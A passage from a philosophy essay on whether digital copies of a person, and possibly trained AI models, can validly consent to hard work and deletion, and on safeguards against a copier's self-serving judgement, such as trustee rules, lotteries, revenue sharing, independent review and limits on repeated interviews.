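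A copy altered in either of the last two ways no longer has Ana's values, so she cannot argue that it would agree because it shares them. She could avoid this problem by altering herself first and then making an exact copy. Both of them would then give their own hardship a fifth of its old weight, and premise 1 would be true again. But Ana would have to live with the change, and she might accept bad treatment from clients and friends for the rest of her life. If she plans to reverse the change in herself as soon as the copy is running, she will share the copy's values only long enough to claim that it would agree.

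A copier can also influence the answer without changing anyone's values. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation that a fictional company called OpenMind builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. For many office tasks, Emma works best when she believes that she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. If she agreed to something in that state, her agreement would be based on a false belief.

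Ana could get a similar effect without deceiving anyone. She could save her state on the first morning after a holiday, when she is rested and optimistic, and start every copy from that. This is a milder version of choosing which person to copy. Each copy would have accurate memories and Ana's own values, but if she would accept the job on only three or four mornings a year, the copy's agreement depends on which morning she saved.

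### Whether sincere willingness is enough

Philosophers have argued about designed willingness mainly in connection with robot servants. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends making them. He imagines a robot that loves the look and smell of fresh laundry and comes to your house hoping to do some. He says slavery is wrong, but that this robot is not a slave, because slaves have to work against their will and the robot is doing what it most wants to do. He compares it to a retriever. Breeders gave retrievers a love of fetching because it was useful, but he argues that nobody wrongs a retriever by throwing it a stick, and that making the dog much cleverer would not obviously change that. He adds that if the robot ever reasons its way out of its love of laundry, people must let it leave.

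Petersen acknowledges a persistent objection that the same argument would allow people to engineer human servants. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state breeds and raises a class of humans to embrace menial work. Petersen shares the feeling that this is wrong but finds it hard to say why. A life spent on laundry may be poorer than one with friendship and philosophy, which is a good reason not to divert a particular person from the richer life to the poorer one. But the robot never had a richer life to lose, so making it just adds one contented individual to the world. Petersen admits that treating such additions as harmless leads towards a notorious puzzle in population ethics, which he cannot solve.

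This defence fits the altered copy poorly. Petersen limits it to minds that have their servile desires from the start, and he considers it plainly wrong to give an existing person servile desires they would have rejected. The altered copy began as a complete record of Ana, with all her friendships and objections, and an engineer then reduced how much it cared about itself. Ana could reply that the mind the engineer changed was hers, and that she approved. But she approved of giving these desires to somebody else, and would have refused if the engineer had offered to alter her own mind and send her to the desk.

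Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, reject Petersen's conclusion even for minds that people design from scratch. They describe a talking cow in a futuristic restaurant that comes to the table, invites the diners to feel how tender its rump is, and looks forward to killing itself for their dinner. The cow has the mental capacities of a person and seems to consent, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think its makers wronged it by giving it no sense of its own worth, so that it treats its life as less important than somebody's tasty meal. They therefore propose that any AI deserving the same moral consideration as a human should have a proper appreciation of its own value.

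Schwitzgebel and Garza do not object to every sacrifice. People sometimes die for their children or their country, and we may admire them for it. But they also describe an AI soldier that will throw itself in front of a truck to spare a human comrade a 5% risk of death. It calls this honour and duty, because its makers programmed it never to think otherwise. Its life is worth as much as the human's, so it is making a very bad exchange. By this standard, Ana's copy may show no lack of self-respect if the fee will save many lives, but its willingness is closer to the cow's if the fee will repaint a clubhouse.

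Sun Probe is a harder case for them. This conscious spacecraft begins its life by diving into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission, and its makers designed it to find this ecstatic. The mission is valuable, so the probe does not clearly lack self-respect. Schwitzgebel and Garza suspect the problem is how it acquired its desires. They contrast it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, meets people with other values, and eventually chooses the same dive. The two could be identical except for their memories, but only Second Probe had a chance to want something else. Their second proposal is therefore that an AI able to reflect on its values should get a long opportunity to explore and perhaps change them.

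A copy of Ana resembles both probes. Like Sun Probe, it wakes up at the start of a mission that someone else has planned, but its values come from a real childhood and many real decisions, as Second Probe's do. It plausibly inherits the benefit of that history, since Ana's reflection actually happened and shaped what the copy wants. A company that gave Sun Probe false memories of school could not say the same of Sun Probe. But the proposal also concerns the future, and a copy that works on contracts for sixty days and is then deleted has little chance to discover new values.

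A naturally docile person, of the kind Caplan expects employers to choose, would also pass the test of history. An example from the philosopher Thomas Hill helps show what may be wrong with relying on such a person's agreement. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) describes Hill's case of a wife who is wholly devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he likes and invites the guests he wants to see. She is sincere, but Hill thinks she lacks self-respect.

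This matters for consent because consent waives a claim, and people can hardly waive a claim they don't think they have. Suppose that two copies sincerely accept the document review. The first thinks it could reasonably ask for wages and a retirement, but would rather see the money go to the cause. The second thinks its own wishes count for nothing beside Ana's. Both have the same claim, but only the first knows it and waives it. The second copy's agreement does not release Ana, even if she predicted that agreement perfectly. One sign of the difference is whether a copy's answer depends on the terms. A copy that would accept sixty days of work for no reason as readily as for a malaria charity is probably deferring rather than deciding.

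Bales argues that making a willing servant wrongs it even if it is happy, free to leave at any time, and never had other desires, mainly because its desires are *derivative*. It vacuums because a human wants a clean room and cooks because a human wants to eat, so it has no aims independent of somebody else's. Schwitzgebel and Garza make a similar point about a robot butler whose desires depend on its master's, but not the other way round. If the master irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the butler has to adopt the same circular preferences, and if the master dies, the butler's desires have to be completely revised.

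His other reason concerns where the desires came from. He borrows a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hypnotises Beth, an easygoing graduate student, to make her as hard-working as the most industrious student in the department. The two students now have much the same motives, yet it seems natural to say that the other student governs her own life and Beth no longer does.

Bales replies to Petersen that retrievers have plenty of wishes of their own and often want to fetch for longer than their owners want to throw. He also argues that a servant can have a complaint even if it would otherwise not exist. In a case from Gregory Kavka, a couple have a child just so they can sell it into slavery, and Bales thinks this is wrong even if the child would be better off as a slave than never existing. He does not claim that these reasons always outweigh others, and he acknowledges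 that he may be projecting a human concern with autonomy onto AIs.

Beth's position is much like that of Ana's altered copy. The hard worker is more like an original whom a company selects, but *copies* of the hard worker are a less clear case. They would work hard for the same reasons she does, yet the dean would have made them because their hard work suited him. According to Bales, people have less autonomy if they have their desires because those desires serve their creator's interests. This could mean that the copies have less autonomy than the hard worker, although their minds are exactly like hers. Bales could accept that, since he thinks autonomy depends partly on how others treat a person. Someone who disagrees could still criticise the dean for filling a department with people who exist for his convenience.

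His objection to derivative desires applies much more to Caplan's selfless workaholics than to Ana's copy. The copy wants the donation made because it cares about the cause, and it would still care if Ana lost interest.

The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski argues that criminal law should allow people to create AI servants with humanlike moral status, except perhaps extremely servile ones, though creating them may well be immoral. Hughes's ban on loyalty drugs is easier to defend than a ban on creating willing servants, because it protects workers who already exist and have something to lose.

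### When a company trained the original

Successors of today's language models may have interests of their own. If so, the trained model would be the original, each running instance a copy, and the copier a company that had also shaped the model's values. Unlike Ana, who consulted values she already had for reasons unconnected with the job, the company would be consulting values it had given the model.

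It is also unclear whether Petersen's defence would cover such a model. Training changes a network through many small adjustments. If nobody with desires exists until the end, the company has created a willing servant from scratch. If someone with desires already exists halfway through, the later adjustments change what that individual wants, which Petersen condemns. Bales notes that AIs made by machine learning might undergo this kind of brainwashing and leaves them out of his argument.

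Emma's makers clearly change an existing mind. They cannot write in her final values at the start, so they cultivate them over millions of years of simulated experience. They erase unwelcome thoughts and give her a strong aversion to examining her own values. By the end, she holds the values deeply and they feel authentic to her. That feeling is therefore no evidence that she arrived at them freely.

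OpenMind might respond by asking Emma for her consent. Bradley and Saad object that this faces a start-up problem. If training produces Emma's consent, then that training began without it. The company could ask her halfway through, but she would answer with the values that the first half of the training had given her. Ana can at least decide about changes to her own mind before an engineer makes them, whereas a model has no earlier self with settled views for the company to consult.

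Consent has to be informed, but OpenMind tests Emma by deceiving her about where she is and whether her choices have real effects. The treatment would normally harm her and mainly benefits other people, so the company needs unusually good evidence that she agrees, as doctors do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger. Training also keeps changing her, so consent she gives at one stage may not last until the next.

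Shaping someone's values without their agreement does not always invalidate their later consent. Parents and teachers shape children before the children can agree to it, and the adults they become can still consent to things. Bostrom and Shulman likewise think it is not generally wrong to design AIs with particular motivations. The aim of the training seems to matter. If a company trains a model to enjoy solving problems and then asks whether it would like to solve some, the model's answer can come from an enjoyment of its own. If the company trains the model to say that its working conditions are fair, a yes shows only that the training worked. The second kind of training is like teaching a child that she owes her parents her wages, which mostly benefits the parents, rather than teaching her to love music, which benefits her.

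Many cases would fall in between. Training that makes a model agreeable to customers might also make it agreeable about its own deletion, even if nobody intended this. Asking more instances would not help, because if a million instances of the same trained network all accept, they are only repeating the same trained answer. A company that retrains the model after every refusal will probably get a yes eventually, much like someone who reruns a copy until it agrees.

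Bostrom and Shulman want AIs to approve of having been created. A company could achieve this by treating its AIs better or by making them easier to please, and the second is probably cheaper. Bostrom and Shulman also propose not creating miserable minds, even ones that would approve of their creation, which rules out an AI that suffers badly and has learned to be grateful for it.

It does not rule out every doubtful case. Suppose Ana's engineer combines two of the changes in the table, so that the copy finds the work no hardship and gives its own deletion only a fifth of the usual weight. Its sum is 10 − 4.4 = +5.6. The copy agrees to the job, is not miserable, and would approve of its creation. Schwitzgebel and Garza could still object that it values its own life too little. Bostrom and Shulman might also object, since they want regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would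 not be good enough because of how others treat them or how they are made.

Nobody knows whether the successors of today's models will have moral interests. Bradley and Saad argue only that the chance is too large to ignore. For an emulation like Emma, they suggest a probability of at least 50% that she is conscious and has moral interests. They add that even a 1% chance of interests comparable to a human's would require a justification for her treatment, given how many copies would run and for how long.

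The justification for a copy's hardships might have to come from something other than consent. Schwitzgebel and Garza acknowledge that AIs free to reject our values would be less useful and more dangerous, and they think it might be wise never to create AIs that deserve this freedom. A company that does create them may have to shape and restrict them to protect everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs may be owed compensation for restrictions that public safety requires. Developers could save the states of early systems now and benefit them later, when it is safer to do so, which would require the company to give something up, unlike training the AIs to consent.

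## The copier's stake in the answer, and safeguards against it

Ana decides what her copy would accept, and she can get the answer wrong without training anyone or meaning any harm. If she concludes that it would accept the review, she keeps a client, her cause gets the fee, and she avoids sixty days of reading documents. Giving the fee away therefore doesn't make her impartial. A company that hires out copies has an even clearer interest in concluding that they would consent.

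### Judging fairness with something to gain

People tend to see a division as fair when it favours them. In one experiment, participants considered two people who had done the same work, one for seven hours and the other for ten. The seven-hour worker had received $25, and participants had to say what the ten-hour worker should get. Those in the ten-hour worker's position suggested $35.24 on average, close to equal hourly pay, while those in the seven-hour worker's position suggested $30.29. Paying by the hour and paying everyone the same are both defensible, and each group leaned towards the principle that suited it.

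In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein review experiments on how this bias affects negotiations. In some of them, researchers randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit and gave both sides the same case materials. The two sides still disagreed about what settlement was fair, which made them less likely to reach one. Babcock and Loewenstein trace the bias to people weighing information selectively. Bargainers were more likely to settle if they learned which side they were on only after reading the materials. A field study also found the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

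These results apply almost directly to Ana, because she is judging the fairness of a deal she is part of, regardless of how copies think. Her situation is worse in one respect. When a plaintiff has an inflated idea of what is fair, the defendant eventually rejects it, and the lawsuit deadlocks. Ana's copy does not exist yet and cannot reject anything, so the same bias leads her to accept the deal quickly on the copy's behalf.

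### Leaving work to a future self

Ana may also ask too much of the copy because she will not live through its sixty days. In 2008, the psychologist Emily Pronin and two colleagues compared how people treat themselves, other people and their own future selves. SBS's *Why you keep signing your future self up for stuff* describes an experiment they ran in Princeton dormitories during midterm exams. A woman posing as a fellow first-year asked students how much time, from fifteen minutes to six hours, they could spend tutoring classmates who were in danger of failing. One group offered about 27 minutes on average for that same week. Another offered an hour and a half for the next semester's exam week. A third group, asked to estimate what first-years in general could spare, said about two hours.

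Nautilus' *Why We Procrastinate* describes another of the experiments, in which students believed that drinking more of a mixture of ketchup and soy sauce would benefit science more. They chose two tablespoons for themselves that day, but half a cup, four times as much, for their future selves or for other students.

When the experimenter reminded some students that they would have the same work and worries next semester, and would basically be the same person, their offers for next semester fell to about 45 minutes. They already knew this, so much of the original generosity seems to have come from not thinking about what the week would be like, and not simply from expecting more free time.

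The broader idea that people treat their future selves as strangers calls for some caution. FORRT's *Temporal differences in trait self-ascription*, an entry in a record of replications, lists one attempt, in 2021, to repeat a related 2006 finding about how people describe their future selves. The results were mixed. Molouki (2017), in *Are Future Selves Really Treated Like Others?*, asked people to divide money between their present selves and either a future self or another person. Need, deservingness, liking and similarity influenced both decisions in much the same way, but people gave more money to future selves than to others even after Molouki accounted for all four factors. Molouki and Bartels (2019), in *Are future selves treated like others?*, answer their title's question with "Yes and no".

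Ana needs to know how people treat a future self who will be in a very different position from their own. The closest evidence is from *Do Yourself a Favor* (Burum, 2014). Fifty Harvard students each prepared one side of a fictional custody dispute, chatting online with two teammates whom the experimenter was secretly playing. Half then learned that they would argue the other side against their old teammates in a debate the following week. All the students also had to search eleven pages of letters for four-letter animal names, a very dull task, and could choose how many pages to leave until the second session.

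Students who were staying on their team left an average of 2.12 pages of work, while those who were switching left 5.16. The switchers also felt less connected to the people they would be in a week and liked them less, although the study was too small to show that this was why they left more work. According to Molouki, a later version by Burum and two colleagues found that people left about as much work for a future self who was switching teams as for a stranger, but less for a future self who was staying.

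A new side in a mock debate is a small change compared with the difference between Ana's evening at home and her copy's evening at the desk, so she may well be less generous to the copy than the students were to themselves. This is conjecture, since nobody has run the experiment with copies. She might instead be more generous, because she and the copy start with the same memories and she might feel closer to it than to any stranger. But the students had a reason for restraint that Ana lacks. A student who left five pages until next week would have to do them then, whereas Ana can leave all sixty days to the copy.

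### Hardship that one is not feeling

Even if Ana cared about the copy as much as herself, she could underestimate how bad the review will be. *Predicting Hunger* describes what the economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues call a *cold-to-hot empathy gap*, in which people who are calm or comfortable misjudge what they will want when they are not. After a huge dinner, people say they will skip breakfast, but they eat their usual breakfast the next morning. Psychologists have found a similar gap for pain. People judge exposure to cold to be harsher treatment while their hand is in iced water than when it is warm, and the effect disappears soon after they take it out. Ana's memory of long nights of document review may therefore help her less than she thinks.

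In the earlier worked example, the job was worth 10 to the cause and the copy's hardship was 30. Suppose Ana gives the copy's hardship full weight but, sitting comfortably at home, imagines it as only 9. She calculates 10 − 9 = +1 and takes the job. Telling her to care more about the copy would not change her answer, because she already gives its hardship full weight but underestimates how bad it will be.

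Burum and the psychologist Daniel Gilbert found another possible source of error. The Templeton Foundation reports that people who did not know whether they would later have a disgusting or a delicious drink left their future selves the largest amount of unpleasant work. Those expecting the disgusting drink left as much as those expecting the delicious one, although the researchers had predicted they would leave less. Gilbert called the result preliminary. If it holds up and extends to copies, Ana's uncertainty about how the last evening will feel could make her less careful about it, when it ought to make her more careful.

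The copy is also distant from Ana both socially and in time. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* points out that people who help future generations are helping people they don't know and who may not exist yet, and that those who care less about rewards for socially distant people also tend to care less about rewards that come later. Ana knows her copy better than anyone knows a future generation, but the copy doesn't exist yet either when she decides.

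### Why the law restricts honest trustees

The law has long dealt with people who could profit from decisions they make for others. A trustee, for example, manages property for somebody else, often a child. A court can generally undo a trustee's purchase of trust property, even at a fair price, unless the trust's terms, the court or the beneficiaries allowed it.

In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case from 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease was due to expire, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court did not find that the trustee had cheated anyone, but it still made him give up the lease and its profits. It worried that if other trustees could keep a lease whenever a landlord turned the child down, they would have little reason to try hard to renew it for the child.

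Such rules do not assume that trustees are dishonest. A trustee controls most of the evidence about what happened, and a child cannot check it. A trustee's judgement may also shift without the trustee noticing, so sincerity is weak evidence that the decision was fair. Taking away the profit is simpler than working out what the trustee was thinking. Similarly, guardians usually need a court's permission to buy property from the people they look after, and many American states stop doctors from acting as health-care proxies for their own patients unless the doctor and patient are related.

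Medical practice is more lenient with families. A wife may decide about her unconscious husband's treatment even if she will inherit his house. Relatives often guess a patient's wishes wrongly, but they usually know and love the patient, and nobody else is likely to do better. A doctor must also consider the treatment appropriate, and can go to court if the wife seems to be acting against her husband's interests. Ana could argue that this exception should cover her too, since she knows the copy better than any wife knows her husband, but nobody in her plan has the doctor's role. Unlike the wife, Ana also created the situation in which the copy can't be asked.

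In the IEET essay, Rothblatt requires whoever consents for a new digital mind to put its interests first. That condition concerns the person's motives, while the trustee's rule concerns their position. If Ana is sincere but biased, she could meet Rothblatt's condition in her own opinion, and perhaps in everyone else's, yet fail a test based only on whether she profits from saying yes. Rothblatt also drops the condition in cases like Ana's, because if original and copy are one person, there is no second party for the original to exploit.

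If courts treated Ana as a trustee, the simplest remedy would be to take away her gain. She could still make the copy if she thought the work was worth doing for no gain. Several other safeguards would let her keep some of the gain.

### Drawing lots after the copying

Ana could commit in advance to drawing lots with her copy. The winner would keep the home, the husband and the practice, and the loser would do the review and face deletion. This corrects Ana's habit of counting the copy's burden for less than her own, since the burden might fall on her. She would be in much the same position as the bargainers who read the evidence before learning which side they were on. As in the earlier example where Ana does not know which of the two she will be, an even chance of 30 or 6 averages 18, so she turns down a job worth only 10.

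Drawing lots does not correct an empathy gap. If Ana imagines the hardship as 15 instead of 30, her average is (15 + 3) ÷ 2 = 9, and she accepts a draw she would have refused had she known what the work was like. The draw would be fair, but neither woman would have understood the terms when she agreed to it.

She could also get around the lots by adding people to the draw. If she makes nine copies for a job that needs one worker, ten women draw and only one loses. Her average burden, even with the correct figure of 30, falls to (0.1 × 30) + (0.9 × 6) = 8.4, and she accepts. The worker is no better off, and eight other women have no home, practice or husband to go back to. If Ana has made no arrangements for them, they face deletion too. To prevent this, the rules could limit the draw to the number of places to fill, which in Ana's original plan means one desk and one home.

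A cruder trick is to hold the draw among the copies only. That is fair between the copies, but Ana runs no risk, so she has no more reason to think about the terms than before. Even if she takes part, somebody else has to run the draw and control the hardware, or she could delete a copy that wins and start again. Drawing lots also doesn't help against a company that copies its employees, because its owners won't agree to do the copies' work themselves.

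### Giving the copy a share

Giving the copy a share of the proceeds compensates it and reduces Ana's gain from saying yes. The smaller her own share, the less reason she has to favour that answer, which is how the trustee's rule works. Sharing does little to make her forecast more accurate, and she still makes the decision.

A copy cannot spend money after Ana deletes it, so its share of the fee would have to pay for its retirement, meaning its life after the review. Retirement would spare it the 22 units of hardship that come from deletion, leaving the 8 that come from the work. If retirement takes a fifth of the fee, and the good the donation does shrinks in proportion, the cause gains 8 units instead of 10. The cause's gain minus the copy's hardship is then 8 − 8 = 0, compared with −20 under the original plan. The copy would agree if retirement cost any less.

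Ana also does better by her own standards. She gives the copy's hardship a fifth of its weight, so her sum rises from +4 to 8 − 1.6 = +6.4. She should be willing to spend up to 44% of the fee on the copy's retirement, the point at which the original plan would be equally good for her. If retirement costs close to the dollar a year that Hanson assumed, a copier who schedules a deletion probably hasn't checked what retirement would cost.

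| Plan | Gain to the cause | Ana's sum | The copy's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, then deletion | 10 | +4 | −20 |
| Work, then retirement costing 10% of the fee | 9 | +7.4 | +1 |
| Work, then retirement costing 20% of the fee | 8 | +6.4 | 0 |
| Work, then retirement costing 44% of the fee | 5.6 | +4 | −2.4 |

The obvious way to evade a duty to share is to manipulate the accounts. Ana could promise the copy half of the profit, then charge it for the hardware, the electricity and interest on the money she spent to create it, until there is no profit left. She could divide the share among twelve copies that work five days each, so that each gets a twelfth of the money but needs as much to retire as a single copy would. She might also say that the copy has already had its share because the donation goes to a cause it cares about, although she cares about that cause too and gets the same satisfaction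 without doing the work. A rule that guaranteed each copy a fixed period of running time, whatever the job earned, would be harder to manipulate than a percentage.

### Independent review

Someone with nothing to gain could decide whether Ana's plan may go ahead. This addresses her self-serving judgement most directly, but reviewers who have never been copies may underestimate the hardship as she does. They would judge it better if they interviewed copies that had finished similar jobs, which is possible only if some of those copies are still running.

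Rothblatt's IEET essay describes how reviewers might test a new kind of digital mind. They would first allow a small part of it to run for a short time, as a drug company starts with a small dose, and would permit more only if earlier trials had caused no pain or fear. If instruments detected a serious problem, the mind would go into a sleep mode. Rothblatt doubts that the first mindclones will get much of this protection, because regulators will not yet believe that software can suffer.

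Sleep mode would matter even more for copies that run quickly. If a committee takes thirty days to answer a complaint from a copy running at a thousand times human speed, the copy experiences a wait of about eighty-two years. The committee would have to pause the work while it considered the complaint, or include reviewers who run at the same speed.

Reviewers also need a rule to apply. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed one for digital duplicates, the partial recreations of real people that companies can already make. Under their principle, creating and using a duplicate is permissible if five conditions are all met.

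- The person it imitates gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use, and can withdraw that consent.
- Its use has at least some small positive value.
- People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
- Someone has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm.
- The situation does not call for the real person to be there.

Ana's plan could pass. She consents, the donation does some good, the client knows who is reading the documents, and nobody needs the original Ana to be at the desk. Whether she has done enough to reduce harm depends on whose harm counts. The harms that Danaher and Nyholm discuss, such as identity theft, fraud and loss of trust, fall on the person imitated or on the public. Danaher and Nyholm list as a benefit that people could hand boring, dangerous or unpleasant tasks to a duplicate.

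That is reasonable if the duplicate is a chatbot that feels nothing, which is the case they mainly have in mind. They suggest that the principle might need little change for more complete duplicates. But a duplicate that has experiences is also a party to the arrangement, and the principle requires only the consent of the person it was copied from. If the principle were applied to full copies, Ana could approve her own plan. The most natural fix would be to also require the copy's informed and continuing consent.

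Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, starts from the opposite assumption, that a humanlike emulation may have the same moral status as the person whose brain it came from. In one thought experiment, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo turned into a child with good prospects. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar alter the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. Balthasar could accept if everyone always did what justice required, but he clearly should not in a world of sadists. Real people are somewhere in between, so whether he may create someone that vulnerable depends largely on what stops him and others from abusing the power.

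Chomanski doubts that licences, inspectors or ethics boards would be enough, because the people who run them are as imperfect as the copiers. Anyone who wanted the money or prestige of making emulations would have a reason to influence who gets a licence. Chomanski cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's well-being, and sees little solid evidence about how well research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. But weak evidence for a safeguard doesn't show that it fails, and a copy with no reviewer is hardly safer.

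A copier can evade review by applying to several committees. If each committee has a 20% chance of approving Ana's plan and they decide independently, applying to five gives her a 67% chance of at least one approval. Committees could prevent this by sharing their rejections. If Ana offered to fill the committee with copies of herself, they would be quick and well informed, but they would have inherited her opinion of the plan, and none of them would be the copy who endures its hardships.

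Chomanski's own proposal relies on competition. Emulations would earn money and spend some of it on protection agencies, which would look after them well to avoid losing them to a rival. Emulations might also choose which country to belong to, and governments would then compete for their taxes. The proposal follows from Chomanski's account of extreme vulnerability. A person is extremely vulnerable, on this account, when she lacks something she needs, can get it from only one source, and depends on that source's discretion. Having more suppliers makes her less vulnerable, as long as they are independent of one another.

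Ana's copy could not afford an agency, because it earns nothing. Even if it could pay, an agency might value Ana's repeat business more than that of a client who will be gone in sixty days. The proposal therefore works better for copies that keep a share of what they earn and go on living. Chomanski adds that if copying preserved personal identity, people could sign up with an agency before being emulated. Ana, the copier, would then be choosing her copy's protector.

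For animal-like emulations, which cannot sign contracts, Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same idea could help short-lived copies, since someone who found the records of a deleted copy's sixty days could sue for it and would have a financial reason to look for them.

### Asking the copy when it wakes

If the copier's predictions are unreliable, the copy's own answer can replace them. Interviewing the copy on its first morning corrects for Ana's interest in hearing yes and her tendency to discount the copy's burden, because the copy has neither. The interview only partly corrects the empathy gap, since the copy has not yet lived through the later weeks either.

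The interview is of little use unless the copy would lose almost nothing by refusing. An interviewer other than Ana should tell the copy that it is the copy, what the work involves and how the job ends. The money for retirement must already be set aside, as with the offer to leave on day forty, and Ana should have promised to do the review herself if the copy refuses.

Even a carefully run interview fails as a safeguard if Ana can repeat it until she likes the result. Suppose each copy started from her saved state has a 0.2 probability of agreeing, because the answer might depend on the interviewer's wording, the time of day or which worry comes to mind first. Ana deletes each copy that refuses and starts another. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one yes in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 98.8% for twenty attempts. If each interview takes ten minutes of the copy's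 time, all twenty take twelve seconds of Ana's.

Ana can then show the client a recording of a calm, well-informed copy accepting the job. Even if everything in the recording is true, someone who sees only the recording learns almost nothing about whether Ana's values support the plan, because she would nearly always have obtained one like it. For example, suppose the client starts out thinking it equally likely that Ana's copies are reluctant and agree 20% of the time, or that they are willing and agree 80% of the time.

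| Attempts allowed | Chance of a yes from reluctant copies | Chance of a yes from willing copies | Chance that the copies are willing, given a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 67.2% | over 99.9% | 59.8% |
| 10 | 89.3% | nearly 100% | 52.8% |
| 20 | 98.8% | nearly 100% | 50.3% |

A yes from a single attempt raises the client's confidence from 50% to 80%. If Ana had up to twenty attempts, a yes raises it to only 50.3%. If seven copies refused before the eighth agreed, that sequence is 4,096 times as likely from reluctant copies as from willing ones. A client who sees only the eighth copy's answer can therefore mistake strong evidence against the plan for evidence in its favor.

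The eighth copy's consent is actual and may permit the first hour of work, but it doesn't support Ana's claim that a mind with her values would accept the job. All eight copies had the same values when they woke, so the last one's yes reflects whatever happened to vary between the interviews more than anything it cares about. If the interviewer asked it again the next morning and its answers varied in the same way, it would have only a 20% chance of agreeing. Ana might reply that an employer may ask eight people and hire the only volunteer. That volunteer, however, differs from the seven who refused, perhaps because she needs the money or likes the work.

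The 98.8% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If every copy woke in the same state and heard the same words, all twenty might give the same answer, and the chance of getting at least one yes would still be 20%. Ana would then have a reason to change something each time. She could mention the donation earlier, wake the copy after a better night's sleep, or leave out the part about the last evening. She would learn which presentation works, and the chance of a yes might rise with each attempt.

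One remedy is to fix the number of interviews in advance and count every answer. If the rule required at least three of five copies to agree, reluctant copies would pass only about 6% of the time and willing ones about 94%. Someone must also check that Ana did not hold earlier rounds in private. An interview leaves no trace once she deletes the copy and its records, so the company that runs the hardware would need to log each time a copy is started. Chomanski suggests that protection agencies might find secret emulation laboratories by monitoring energy use, though running one copy for a few minutes would probably use too little energy to notice.

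Ana would also have less reason to repeat the interview if she had to support every copy that refused. At a 20% chance of agreement, four copies refuse, on average, before one accepts, so she would have to fund four retirements for each worker, in addition to the worker's own. If better terms raised the chance to 80%, she would have to support only one refusing copy for every four that accepted.
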